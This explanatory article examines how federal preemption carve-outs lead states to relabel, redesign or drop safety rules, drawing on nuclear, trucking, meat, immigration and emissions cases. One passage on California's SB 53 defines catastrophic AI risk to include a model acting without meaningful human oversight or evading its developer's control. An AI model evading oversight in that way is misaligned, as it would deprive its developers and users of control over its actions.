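# How preemption carve-outs change the safety rules that states write

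## What is a preemption carve-out, and why might it change what states write?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate most industries, but Congress can bar the states from writing their own rules when it wants a single national one. It often leaves some kinds of state law in force, such as sales rules or laws that let injured people sue. A provision that does this is a carve-out, and the kind of state law it leaves in force is the spared category. Some carve-outs are savings clauses, which preserve certain state laws or claims. Others let a federal agency grant a waiver, which permits a state to enforce a rule that federal law would otherwise displace.

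When Congress has preempted the obvious rule for reducing some danger, a state legislature has a reason to write a different rule that fits the carve-out. The new rule may protect people as well as the preempted one would have. It may also protect fewer people, or leave out a risk that no carve-out covers. The issue has come up over vehicle emissions, tobacco, medical devices and nuclear power, and since 2025 over artificial intelligence, where proposals to preempt state law would spare subjects such as child safety.

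### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Preemption is express when Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. The trucking law of 1994, for example, forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service of any motor carrier". *The Law of Preemption* (Schweitzer, 2011), a handbook for state attorneys general, cites a count of 355 federal statutes with such provisions.

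Preemption is implied when courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that it displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for Congress, divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as with the safety of nuclear plants. Conflict preemption covers state laws that make it impossible to obey both governments. For example, if federal law requires time-and-a-half pay for overtime, a state cannot order employers to pay the ordinary rate. Conflict preemption also covers state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that rested on a state-law duty to install air bags, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among several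 restraint devices.

A state rule drafted to fit a carve-out can still be blocked by implied preemption, as the air bag case shows. The vehicle safety statute had a savings clause for liability under common law, the law that judges have built up through lawsuits. The Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the express preemption provision did not cover the suit, but it still blocked the suit as an obstacle to the regulators' plan.

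### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. *Preemption*, a guide for public health workers (Mermin, 2009), uses the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones. Its example of a ceiling is the federal law on pesticide labels, under which a state could not require the word "poison" in red letters unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required exactly the same. Mermin concedes that "ceiling" is a loose name, since such a law also rules out weaker state standards. Businesses tend to lobby for ceilings and public health advocates for floors, though he notes exceptions on both sides.

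Carve-outs matter mainly when federal law sets a ceiling, because states can exceed a federal floor without an exception. One statute can set both, as the federal pesticide act does. States may generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA, but, as *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes, the same section forbids them to impose different labelling requirements. The Supreme Court enforced the labelling ceiling in June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case in which a Missouri jury had found against Monsanto for selling the weedkiller Roundup without a cancer warning. The justices held by seven to two that federal law preempts a claim based on a warning the EPA had not required, according to *SCOTUS*, a bulletin from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

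### The parts of an express provision

The cigarette clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* bars any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that applies "with respect to the advertising or promotion" of cigarettes bearing the federal warning. The trigger words are "based on," which introduces the ground for the state's rule, and "with respect to," which introduces the preempted subject, advertising or promotion. The bar applies only if a state rule meets both conditions. In 2009 Congress added a carve-out that lets states restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising, even on health grounds. A state may therefore limit where a cigarette poster hangs but may not dictate its wording on health grounds.

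Small differences in the trigger words can greatly change how much state law a clause covers. "Related to" is among the broadest triggers. The Supreme Court applies it to state laws that refer to the federal subject or have a connection with it, and a significant indirect effect can be enough of a connection. Maine once required retailers who shipped tobacco to use delivery companies that verified the recipient. The Court held in 2008 that the federal trucking law preempted this requirement because it dictated a service that carriers had to provide. Read literally, the phrase has no limit, since "everything is related to everything else", as Justice Antonin Scalia remarked in 1997. The Court therefore exempts state laws whose effects are only "tenuous, remote, or peripheral".

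"With respect to" can appear in the bar, the carve-out or both. The federal trucking law uses it in both, and its carve-out preserves the "safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a man who lost a leg when a truck hit his parked vehicle sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment, for hiring a carrier with a poor safety rating. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, took "with respect to" to mean "concerns". A duty to choose carriers carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the carve-out protected the lawsuit from preemption. The broker objected that this reading would leave the bar with little or no effect. Barrett answered that state laws on prices and routes with no relationship to safety would still be preempted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh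 agreed with the result but found the case closer, calling the phrase "somewhat elastic".

The phrase "based on" has also caused disputes. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's unfair trade practices law, alleging that tobacco companies had fraudulently advertised "light" cigarettes. As Schweitzer recounts, five justices held that the suit was not "based on smoking and health", so the cigarette clause did not apply.

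Another common wording bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Congress has used versions of it for meat, pesticides and medical devices. The Congressional Research Service explains that this wording displaces an extra state requirement even when a company could easily obey both, but that under two of these statutes the Supreme Court has let states enforce duties that parallel the federal ones.

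### How Congress marks out a spared category

Congress has used several different kinds of boundary, and the kind it picks determines what sort of rewriting could help a state.

Some carve-outs spare state laws based on their purpose. The Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, preserves state authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Suppose two states passed identical restrictions on power plants, one to hold down electricity bills and the other out of fear of radiation. On its face, the clause would spare only the law meant to hold down bills.

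Congress can instead draw the line by what a state regulates, as it did when it preempted state rules on trucking prices but not on motor vehicle safety. It can also draw the line by who is regulated. The trucking law's safety exception covers rules on brokers who arrange interstate shipments, but the neighbouring provision on brokers' services within a single state has no such exception. C.H. Robinson raised this discrepancy in *Montgomery*, and Barrett wrote, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute," admitting that the reason for it was not obvious.

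The federal pesticide act lets a state regulate the "sale or use" of a pesticide but bars it from adding to the federal requirements for labelling or packaging. After *Durnell*, a state cannot use its courts to put a cancer warning on Roundup's label, but it can still restrict who buys the product and where they spray it.

The boundary of a carve-out can also depend on the legal instrument used. Federal vehicle safety law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, requires state standards to be identical to federal ones, but its carve-out for purchasing lets a state demand more of vehicles "obtained for its own use". A separate sentence preserves common-law liability, so people can still sue, subject to the air bag ruling.

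Immigration law offers an example of states writing laws to fit a carve-out. Congress preempted state penalties on employers of unauthorised workers "other than through licensing and similar laws", a phrase Chief Justice John Roberts quoted in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Whiting* (2011). Several states then passed laws that punished employers through licensing. Arizona's law, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Whiting*, provided for the suspension or revocation of an offending employer's business licences, according to the decision's official summary.

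### Relabelling, redesign and retreat

A state that faces preemption can respond in three ways. Suppose a state plans to require that every portable heater switch itself off when it tips over, and that manufacturers test the wiring of each new model before production. Congress then bars state requirements on heater design that are based on fire safety, but exempts state laws on energy conservation and on how people use heaters.

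A state relabels a rule when it keeps the rule's duties but gives them a new stated purpose or category. The state enacts the same switch requirement as an energy measure, reasoning that a heater lying on its side wastes electricity. Manufacturers build the same heater they would have built under the original bill. Whether the law survives depends on whether a court examines the state's reason or the practical effect on manufacturers.

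In a redesign, the state pursues the same goal by changing the duty, the party it regulates or the point at which it intervenes. Here the state still aims to prevent fires, but it leaves manufacturers alone and forbids landlords to provide heaters without the switch in rented rooms. This protects tenants but not homeowners.

Retreat means dropping the part of the goal that fits no category spared from preemption. Testing a new model's wiring has little to do with saving energy, and a landlord cannot do it, so the state drops that requirement. If faulty wiring causes more fires than tipping over does, the state has kept the less valuable half of its rule. A single bill can combine all three responses. Retreat is the hardest of them to spot because the final text doesn't show what was dropped.

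### Catastrophic risk as California defines it

For AI, the possible retreat of most concern here involves catastrophic risk: a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. California put numbers on the term in SB 53, a statute enacted in September 2025 that obliges developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

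- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The legislature excluded risks from information already public in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software combined with a model, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

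Size limits also apply to models and companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

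The single-incident condition narrows the term considerably. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers in separate conversations probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, however grave the total harm. A rule against catastrophic risk and a carve-out for child safety may therefore cover few of the same harms.

### What would show that a carve-out caused a change

Successive drafts of a state bill can suggest that a carve-out influenced it, for example if a duty disappears or a stated purpose changes soon after the carve-out becomes known, particularly if the new text borrows the carve-out's wording. But legislators revise bills constantly, and a bill can end up in a category exempt from preemption for reasons unrelated to Congress, so comparing drafts proves little without other evidence. California's SB 53 is an example. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee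 analysed an early version that set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and required audits starting in 2030. By the time of a later committee analysis, the threshold was more than 50 people, and the enacted law omits the auditing requirement. The drafts don't show why legislators made these changes. No federal statute preempting state AI law was in force at the time, so removing the audits cannot have been a response to an enacted carve-out, even though it looks just like a retreat in response to one.

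Legislative records can show that lawmakers changed a rule's wording to avoid preemption. For example, a committee report may cite the federal clause, or a sponsor may explain that a lawyer advised the new wording. A record that doesn't mention preemption is weaker evidence against this motive than it seems, because when a carve-out protects laws based on their purpose, a legislator who admits choosing a purpose to escape preemption gives opponents an argument in court.

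The best way to check whether a carve-out shaped a state's rule is to compare it with rules written in states or periods without the federal constraint. If legislatures write the same rule without the constraint, the carve-out explains little. Congress has sometimes made such comparisons possible by amending preemption clauses. The cigarette provision at first barred states from requiring health statements in advertising. Congress broadened it in 1970 to bar any state advertising rule based on health, then loosened it in 2009.

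SB 53 also illustrates the rival explanations. CalMatters's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill and ordered an expert report, and the supporters it lists include a large labour union and groups worried about AI going rogue. A veto, expert advice, lobbying and public demand could therefore each account for parts of the text. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to codify the experts' recommendations, and the legislature cited their report in its findings. States also copy each other. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* likens the incident reporting in an early draft to that in New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the same subject.

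Each explanation would produce a different pattern. If states are copying each other, similar wording should spread whether or not Congress has acted. If lobbying is at work, the changes should favour whoever lobbied, even where no federal clause gives states a reason to make them. If a carve-out is influencing states, the duties it exempts from preemption should survive while those outside it become less common, and this pattern should shift when Congress changes what the carve-out covers.

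## How do courts decide whether a rewritten rule survives?

A state that rewrites a rule to fit a carve-out may still have to persuade a judge that the rule belongs there. Judges have used three approaches. Under a purpose test, the court asks why the state passed the rule. Under a functional test, it asks what the rule makes regulated parties do, whatever the state has called it. In other cases, judges have mainly compared the rule with the wording of the carve-out. Congress's wording influences which approach a court takes but rarely settles it. The nuclear power carve-out refers to purposes, for example, yet U.S. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about how closely courts should examine a state's purposes.

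### California's nuclear moratorium

Nuclear power in the United States began as a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under federal licence, and it gave the federal regulator, today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), control over radiation safety. States continued to decide whether they needed a new plant and what customers should pay, as they did for other power stations. The Act has no express preemption provision, so courts have had to infer the extent of the federal field from the Act's structure and history and from two clauses that preserve state authority. The first, from 1954, covers the "generation, sale, or transmission" of nuclear electricity. The second, the 1959 clause quoted earlier, covers state regulation for purposes other than radiation protection.

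California tested the boundary in the 1970s. Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the country had nowhere to put it permanently. Utilities had built small storage pools because they expected to reprocess the fuel, and the pools were filling up. In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, which cited the threat to the state's land and people and would have barred new nuclear plants until a permanent disposal method existed. The legislature had already passed an alternative that took effect when the proposition failed. Under this law the state could not certify a new nuclear plant until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanent disposal.

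The statute was mostly a relabelling of Proposition 15, and it affected companies hoping to build a reactor in much the same way as the proposition would have. It made one small design change, leaving the federal government to judge whether a disposal method was safe, whereas Proposition 15 would have made California do so. The stated reason also differed. A legislative committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related", reasoning that if storage ran out, utilities would face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down.

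Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to uphold the moratorium. But Justice Byron White, writing for seven of them, rejected the state's broadest argument, that it could refuse new plants until the federal government satisfied its safety concerns. He wrote that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns". A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would fall inside that field even if it contradicted no particular federal rule. California therefore needed what White called a "nonsafety rationale", and he found one in the committee's report.

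The utilities gave several reasons to doubt that the moratorium's purpose was economic. It would end once a disposal method existed, however expensive the method was. California already had a public utilities commission that could reject an uneconomic plant. And the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which was openly about safety. White answered that nobody could estimate disposal costs until the federal government had chosen a method, that a legislature may decide for all plants at once what a commission decides plant by plant, and that Proposition 15 had not passed.

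He conceded that these signs of California's intent were "subject to varying interpretation", but thought the Court should not pursue the question much further. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. An inquiry into motive would also achieve little, because a state that wanted to stop nuclear power could refuse, on economic grounds, to certify each new plant. If states misused that authority, it was up to Congress to respond. The Court accepted California's "avowed economic purpose".

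An economic reason would not have saved every kind of rule. White wrote that a state could not regulate how companies build or operate a nuclear plant, even out of "nonsafety concerns", and he placed Minnesota's attempt to limit radioactive discharges from its plants squarely within the federal field. The purpose test in *Pacific Gas* therefore mattered only if the state was not telling companies how to build or run a reactor. California met that condition because it was only refusing to let them build new ones.

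Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have considered only what the state law did, to avoid "the elusive test of legislative motive". He thought Congress had reserved to the NRC only how to build and operate a plant safely, so a state could decline nuclear power "for any reason", including fear of a meltdown. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but criticised the Court for giving so little useful guidance on preemption. In particular, White had said both that a safety motive would invalidate a state law and that judges should not look very hard for one.

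### Vermont's tapes

Vermont later tried to use the opening that *Pacific Gas* had left, and lost. Entergy bought the Vermont Yankee plant in 2002, and the plant's federal licence ran until March 21, 2012. In 2005 the legislature passed Act 74, which required legislative approval to store waste from operations after March 21, 2012. Act 160, passed in 2006, required legislative approval for the plant to run at all after that date. The NRC renewed the federal licence for another twenty years in 2011, but the legislature never gave its approval, so Vermont Yankee would have had to close.

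Act 160's stated reasons were the state's need for power, the economics and environmental impact of storing waste, and the choice among energy sources. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Vermont, New York and Connecticut, examined whether those were the legislature's real reasons. The trial judge had reviewed many hours of audiotape from committee meetings and floor debates. After learning that federal law preempted state regulation of radiological safety, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another legislator assured a witness that "we carefully don't use that word here". During work on Act 74, one representative praised the committee because its findings had been "emasculated and sanitized".

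This is very direct evidence of relabelling. Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the court, accepted that many legislators probably had other concerns too. He asked whether safety was their primary aim, not their only one, and concluded that the record would meet "any conceivable standard". According to a commentary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, Vermont had listed factors that would seem to satisfy *Pacific Gas*, but "the paper trail was too long".

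Apart from the tapes, Vermont lost because Droney found that its economic arguments did not fit the electricity market. When California passed its moratorium, a utility typically generated its own power and sold it to local customers who had no other supplier, so those customers would have paid for handling a reactor's waste. By the time of the Vermont case, wholesale competition had changed this. Vermont Yankee sold power on a regional market and supplied only about a third of what Vermont used. If its price rose, the state's utilities could buy elsewhere, and they could already buy as much renewable power as the state wanted. Closing the plant would therefore do little to lower Vermont's costs or diversify its power supply. The state's own utility board had estimated in 2006 that cheap power from the plant would save Vermont customers about $61 million between 2008 and 2012.

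Vermont also argued that taxpayers might have to pay to dismantle the plant if Entergy became insolvent. Droney gave this argument little weight because federal rules already required plant owners to set aside money for dismantling.

Some of Vermont's safety requirements were in a contract instead of a statute. In a 2005 memorandum of understanding, Entergy agreed to build its waste storage pad at least 100 feet from a floodplain, monitor the storage casks for heat and radiation, and study whether a nearby riverbank might collapse. The NRC had not required the riverbank study, and Entergy did not consider the risk credible. The company also waived any claim that federal law preempted the utility board's authority. A state official had told legislators that anything involving radiation would be better in an agreement than in the bill. But Act 74 required Entergy to comply with the agreement,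 and the court treated the arrangement as further evidence of a safety motive.

### A uranium mine and the Hudson River

Virginia prohibits uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a deposit near Coles Hill argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). The justices split into three groups of three over the role of legislative motive, as Ebner (2019) describes in *Virginia Uranium Reveals Justices' Differing Views about the Role of Legislative Intent*.

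Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, started from the federal statute, which gives the NRC power over uranium only after someone has removed it from the ground. Mining on private land therefore remains a state matter. If the company were right, he reasoned, neither the states nor the federal government could regulate such mining to protect people from radiation. He also argued that field preemption normally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it", and that judges should not search for hidden intentions unless Congress clearly instructs them to. He distinguished *Pacific Gas* on the ground that nuclear plant construction had always been a federal matter. A court might examine a state's purposes closely when its law came near such a core federal power, but not when it regulated mining.

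Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that a state may regulate mining for any reason, because the Act does not regulate mining. But she objected that Gorsuch's warning about motive "sweeps well beyond the confines of this case". She thought the Court was right to ask in *Pacific Gas* why California acted, because the Act closely regulates plant construction and the savings clause refers to purposes.

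The federal government, siding with the company, had argued that the ban was a pretext and that Virginia was really worried about the radiation hazards of milling the ore and storing the waste, which the NRC does regulate. Ginsburg rejected the argument. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, thought it was the only issue in the case. Nobody had claimed that federal law preempted mining safety, he wrote, so Gorsuch had set out "to defeat an argument that no one made", in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia's *Virginia Uranium v. Warren*. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reported that Roberts would have used the evidence of Virginia's purpose to strike the ban down, and predicted further disputes over legislative purpose.

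Six of the nine justices declined to join Gorsuch's general argument against examining a state's motives, although Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court. A state's reasons can still matter when it regulates something close to the federal agency's own work.

New York's law on the Hudson River comes much closer to that work. The Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, closed in 2021, and Holtec, the company dismantling it, planned to release treated water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the river. In 2023 New York banned discharging radiological substances into the Hudson while a nuclear plant is being decommissioned. Holtec sued, and in September 2025 Judge Kenneth Karas, of the federal trial court in southern New York, held that federal law preempted the ban. The ruling fits the distinction White drew in 1983. A discharge ban tells a nuclear company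 how to handle radioactive material, as Minnesota's limits did, and an economic rationale does little to protect such a rule from preemption. Appeals from the trial court go to the Second Circuit, which decided *Entergy*.

### Towing rules and genuine safety concerns

The carve-out in the federal trucking law protects safety rules from preemption, so cities and states have an incentive to describe economic rules as safety rules. In nuclear power, by contrast, a state must avoid giving safety as the reason for its rule.

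*City of Columbus v. Ours Garage and Wrecker Service* (2002) concerned an Ohio city that required tow-truck operators to hold a city licence, submit to inspections and keep records. The main dispute was whether a carve-out for the authority of "a State" also covered a city. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that it did, because states may delegate their safety powers to local governments. Ginsburg wrote for the majority that local rules on towing prices, routes or services would be exempt only if they were "genuinely responsive to safety concerns". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Columbus's rules qualified.

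Lower courts turned her phrase into a test. In *Cole v. City of Dallas* (2002), another federal appeals court let Dallas deny tow-truck permits to people with certain criminal records, accepting this as a measure to protect the public. In 2006, the Second Circuit applied the test to a New York town's towing law. In an opinion by Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, it held that a court must consider the legislative history as well as any purpose written into the law. *Entergy* cites that opinion to support looking past a state's stated aims.

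Courts consider both the city's motives and whether the rule fits the hazard. The rule must respond to a real hazard, so writing "safety" in the preamble is not enough. A rule that meets this requirement can survive even if the city also had other motives.

### A sales ban treated as a command

Courts give a state's label even less weight under a functional test. In 2008 the Humane Society released undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging and kicking cows that could not stand. California responded by making it a crime for slaughterhouses to buy, receive, or butcher non-ambulatory livestock, including pigs, or to sell their meat for people to eat. If an animal collapsed on the premises, the slaughterhouse had to kill it humanely at once.

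Federal rules, by contrast, let a slaughterhouse hold a pig that could not walk, have a federal inspector examine it and, if it passed, process it for food. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements "in addition to, or different than" those made under the Act on a slaughterhouse's premises, facilities and operations. States may still act on other matters if their action is consistent with the Act.

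In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a trade group for meat companies challenged California's law as it applied to pigs. Most of the provisions told slaughterhouses directly how to handle animals, so the Court easily found them preempted. The ban on sales had the best chance of surviving. The state argued that the ban applied only after the butchering was over, and that states can ordinarily regulate what slaughterhouses sell. Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", because a company that could not sell the meat would have to remove the pig from its production line, as the rest of the law required. Treating the ban as a sales rule "would make a mockery" of the preemption clause, she wrote, since a state could then impose any slaughterhouse regulation it liked by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

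Kagan did not need to decide whether California's aim was to prevent cruelty, protect food safety or something else. She cited *Engine Manufacturers v. South Coast*, a 2004 case in which the Court had held that a vehicle rule could not escape preemption by addressing buyers instead of manufacturers. The principle has limits, since lower courts have upheld bans on selling flavoured tobacco where the federal law expressly spares sales rules from preemption.

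The opinion also left states room to redesign their rules. California pointed out that appeals courts had upheld state bans on slaughtering horses for human food. Kagan answered that those laws kept horses out of the slaughterhouse, while California was regulating what happened to pigs after they arrived. A state may therefore be able to regulate pigs on the farm but not at the plant. She also expected general laws, such as building codes and workplace safety rules, to keep applying to slaughterhouses.

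### Arizona's licensing law

When a carve-out names a legal instrument, a state may only need to use that instrument for its rule to survive. Arizona's law against employing unauthorised workers relied on the federal exception for licensing. A court could suspend a business's licences after a first knowing violation and revoke them permanently after a second. The law defined "license" broadly enough to include the documents that create a corporation. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), business groups argued that Arizona had written a penalty for illegal hiring as a licensing law.

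Roberts, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, thought the law's form was enough for it to survive, because a law that suspends and revokes business licences is, on an ordinary reading, a licensing law. Arizona had also followed the federal scheme closely, using the federal definition of an unauthorised worker and letting its courts consider only the federal government's determination of whether someone had the right to work. The Chamber of Commerce argued in the alternative that the law obstructed Congress's aims. Schweitzer recounts that the Court relied on the express provision to reject several of the Chamber's objections on this ground, reasoning that Arizona's procedures "simply implement the sanctions that Congress expressly allowed".

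Breyer dissented in *Whiting*. He read "licensing" to mean licences connected with hiring, such as those for contractors who supply farm workers. Otherwise, he argued, a state could turn almost any permission it grants into a means of punishing employers, and the exception would undo much of the rule. The majority rejected this argument, but a year later the Court unanimously accepted a similar one from Kagan about sales bans.

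Most of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. Congress had expressly allowed states to punish employers through licensing, so a punitive licensing law fit the exception. The meat statute did not expressly permit sales bans. It preempted additional requirements on slaughterhouse operations, and the Court had to decide whether a sales ban was one of them. States can therefore use a carve-out more easily when it names a method of regulation than when it only implies one.

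### How each approach affects drafting

These approaches could lead to different results for the heater bill from the previous section, which relabels its tip-over switch as an energy measure. Under White's lenient purpose test, the bill probably survives if the findings and the committee report discuss electricity. Under Droney's stricter version, the sponsors would also have to avoid mentioning fires in recorded remarks, and the switch would have to save enough electricity to make the energy purpose believable. Under a functional test, the bill fails if the court sees it as a rule on heater design, since manufacturers would have to fit the same switch as before. If the judge looks only at the carve-out's words, the dispute is over whether a rule about switches is a law on energy conservation, and what the sponsors say about fires doesn't matter.

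Under a purpose test, a legislature benefits from controlling its record. The Vermont committees discussed *Pacific Gas* as a guide to what they could lawfully say, and officials, a law professor and the legislature's own lawyers advised them on wording that avoided mentioning safety. Judge Susan Carney, who concurred in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee LLC v. Shumlin*, warned that deciding such cases on motive gives states "an irresistible incentive" to mask their concerns.

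Besides being dishonest, hiding a rule's safety purpose causes practical problems. When a member of Vermont's nuclear advisory panel began to describe safety risks to the Senate Finance Committee, the chair told the witness to keep to "economic risks". A committee that cannot discuss a hazard openly will find it hard to gather evidence about it or design a good rule against it. Some duties also have no plausible purpose other than safety. A state can present the closure of a nuclear plant as energy planning, but it would struggle to present radiation monitoring that way. In Vermont, such duties ended up in the contract with Entergy, but a state without that bargaining power might have had to give them up.

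Under a functional test, changing a rule's preamble or committee report doesn't help it survive, so the drafters have to change who must act, when, or what they must do. Even then, they have to check what the new duty will cause the federally regulated company to do. California's sales ban, for example, had a different trigger from the rest of the statute, but a slaughterhouse would have had to make the same changes to comply with either.

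When a court decides a case by the wording of an exemption, drafters do best to copy that wording closely. Arizona could openly try to stop illegal hiring. Oddly, it could not fine an employer but could put it out of business, because Congress had exempted the harsher sanction. Copying the wording depends on its meaning being reasonably settled. A draft federal AI bill would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found no consensus on which laws that would cover.

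### Should judges look for motives?

The best argument for examining motive is that a carve-out based on purpose is otherwise too easy to exploit. Droney quoted a 1992 Supreme Court warning that a legislature could nullify almost any federal law it disliked by publishing a committee report about some other state interest. California's 1976 report comes fairly close to that description. Ginsburg relied on a second argument, based on the statute's text. If Congress preserves state regulation "for purposes other than" radiation protection, a judge who refuses to consider purposes ignores part of what Congress wrote. A third argument is that the same rule could sometimes serve either a permitted aim or a forbidden one, so its effects alone would not show which one the legislature intended.

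But a legislature's motive is hard to establish because members may vote for the same law for different reasons, as White pointed out. A motive test also makes a law's validity depend on something that does not change its effects. Blackmun noted that a moratorium hampers the growth of nuclear power equally whatever its framers' motives. Vermont could in principle have passed the same Acts and had a stronger chance in court if its legislators had been better coached on how to discuss them.

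The test also favours states that keep poor records. Vermont told the court that its part-time legislature usually does not record House floor debates, and that its committee tapes often fail to identify the speaker. Droney answered that poor records do not protect a law from scrutiny. That is right as a legal rule, but Entergy would have had much less evidence if the state had recorded nothing. VPIRG, a Vermont campaign group that had backed the state in court, called the decision a blow to open government in its press release *Second Circuit demands an impossible standard in siding with Entergy Louisiana*. The group had an interest in the outcome, but its worry is reasonable.

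Carney's deeper objection was that nobody can decide whether to host a nuclear plant without thinking about safety. Even a purely economic law has some bearing on safety. If judges strike down every statute whose sponsors worried about radiation, states could lose authority that Congress meant them to keep. Blackmun had pointed out that the NRC assesses the dangers of nuclear plants but does not weigh them against the costs and risks of a state's other options. A state that must ignore those dangers cannot weigh them either, which leaves the choice largely to the utility that wants to build.

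Courts can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a rule fits its stated purpose. The market analysis is the stronger part of *Entergy* because whether closing the plant would lower costs does not depend on what anyone said in committee. Judges applying the towing test can similarly ask whether a rule responds to a real hazard. But this draws them into judging policy. A former NRC commissioner testified for Vermont that any sensible energy planner would be preparing for a time without Vermont Yankee. The court was not persuaded, though a state legislature might reasonably have been.

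Carney would have preferred to distinguish laws that impose concrete safety requirements, such as a particular type of backup generator, from laws that only change how a state decides whether to keep a plant. She thought Congress clearly meant to preempt the first kind, but she doubted that it meant to preempt the second, even when legislators were worried about safety. Under that test, the cask requirements would have been preempted and most of the two Acts would have survived. She still voted against Vermont because she believed *Pacific Gas* required her to.

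## Did the California emissions waiver turn climate and fuel policy into air-pollution policy?

Vermont and Arizona passed their laws first and defended them in court afterwards, but California needs a waiver from the EPA before it can enforce a new vehicle standard. It therefore has to explain in advance why its rule counts as control of emissions from new vehicles, the category exempt from preemption. Since 2002 California has used that category to fight climate change as well as smog. This has caused a legal problem, because a limit on a car's carbon dioxide is very nearly a limit on how much petrol it burns, and Congress has barred every state, including California, from setting fuel economy standards.

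### The bar, the waiver and the copying rule

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any standard "relating to the control of emissions" from new motor vehicles or their engines. Congress added the ban in 1967, when carmakers might have faced a different rule in each state. Because the ban covers only new vehicles, states have also tried rules on fleets, taxis and fuels, which raise separate questions.

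Section 209(b) contains the carve-out. The EPA must waive the bar for any state that had adopted its own vehicle emission standards before March 30, 1966, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *State standards*. Only California had done so. The state must first determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. The EPA can then refuse a waiver only if it finds one of three things:

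- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious.
- California does not need "such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the part of the Act that governs federal vehicle standards, which requires, among other things, enough time for manufacturers to develop the technology.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" to the waiver provision in 1977. California wanted tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, even if that meant a looser limit on carbon monoxide. The amendment let the EPA judge California's standards as a whole. When California later sought to regulate greenhouse gases, it used the amendment to argue that the EPA should also judge its need for standards as a whole.

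Section 177, also from 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without applying for their own waivers, provided that their standards are identical and that manufacturers get two years' notice. Vermont, for example, can choose the federal rules or California's, but it cannot write its own, adjust California's to suit its climate or roads, or add a provision that would force carmakers to build a third version of a car.

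### Fuel economy has no waiver

After the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 to save fuel. The act created federal fuel economy standards, which set an average number of miles per gallon for each manufacturer's new cars. While such a standard is in effect, the U.S. Code forbids states to adopt or enforce a law "related to fuel economy standards". Congress later used the same broad phrase, "related to", when it preempted state trucking laws.

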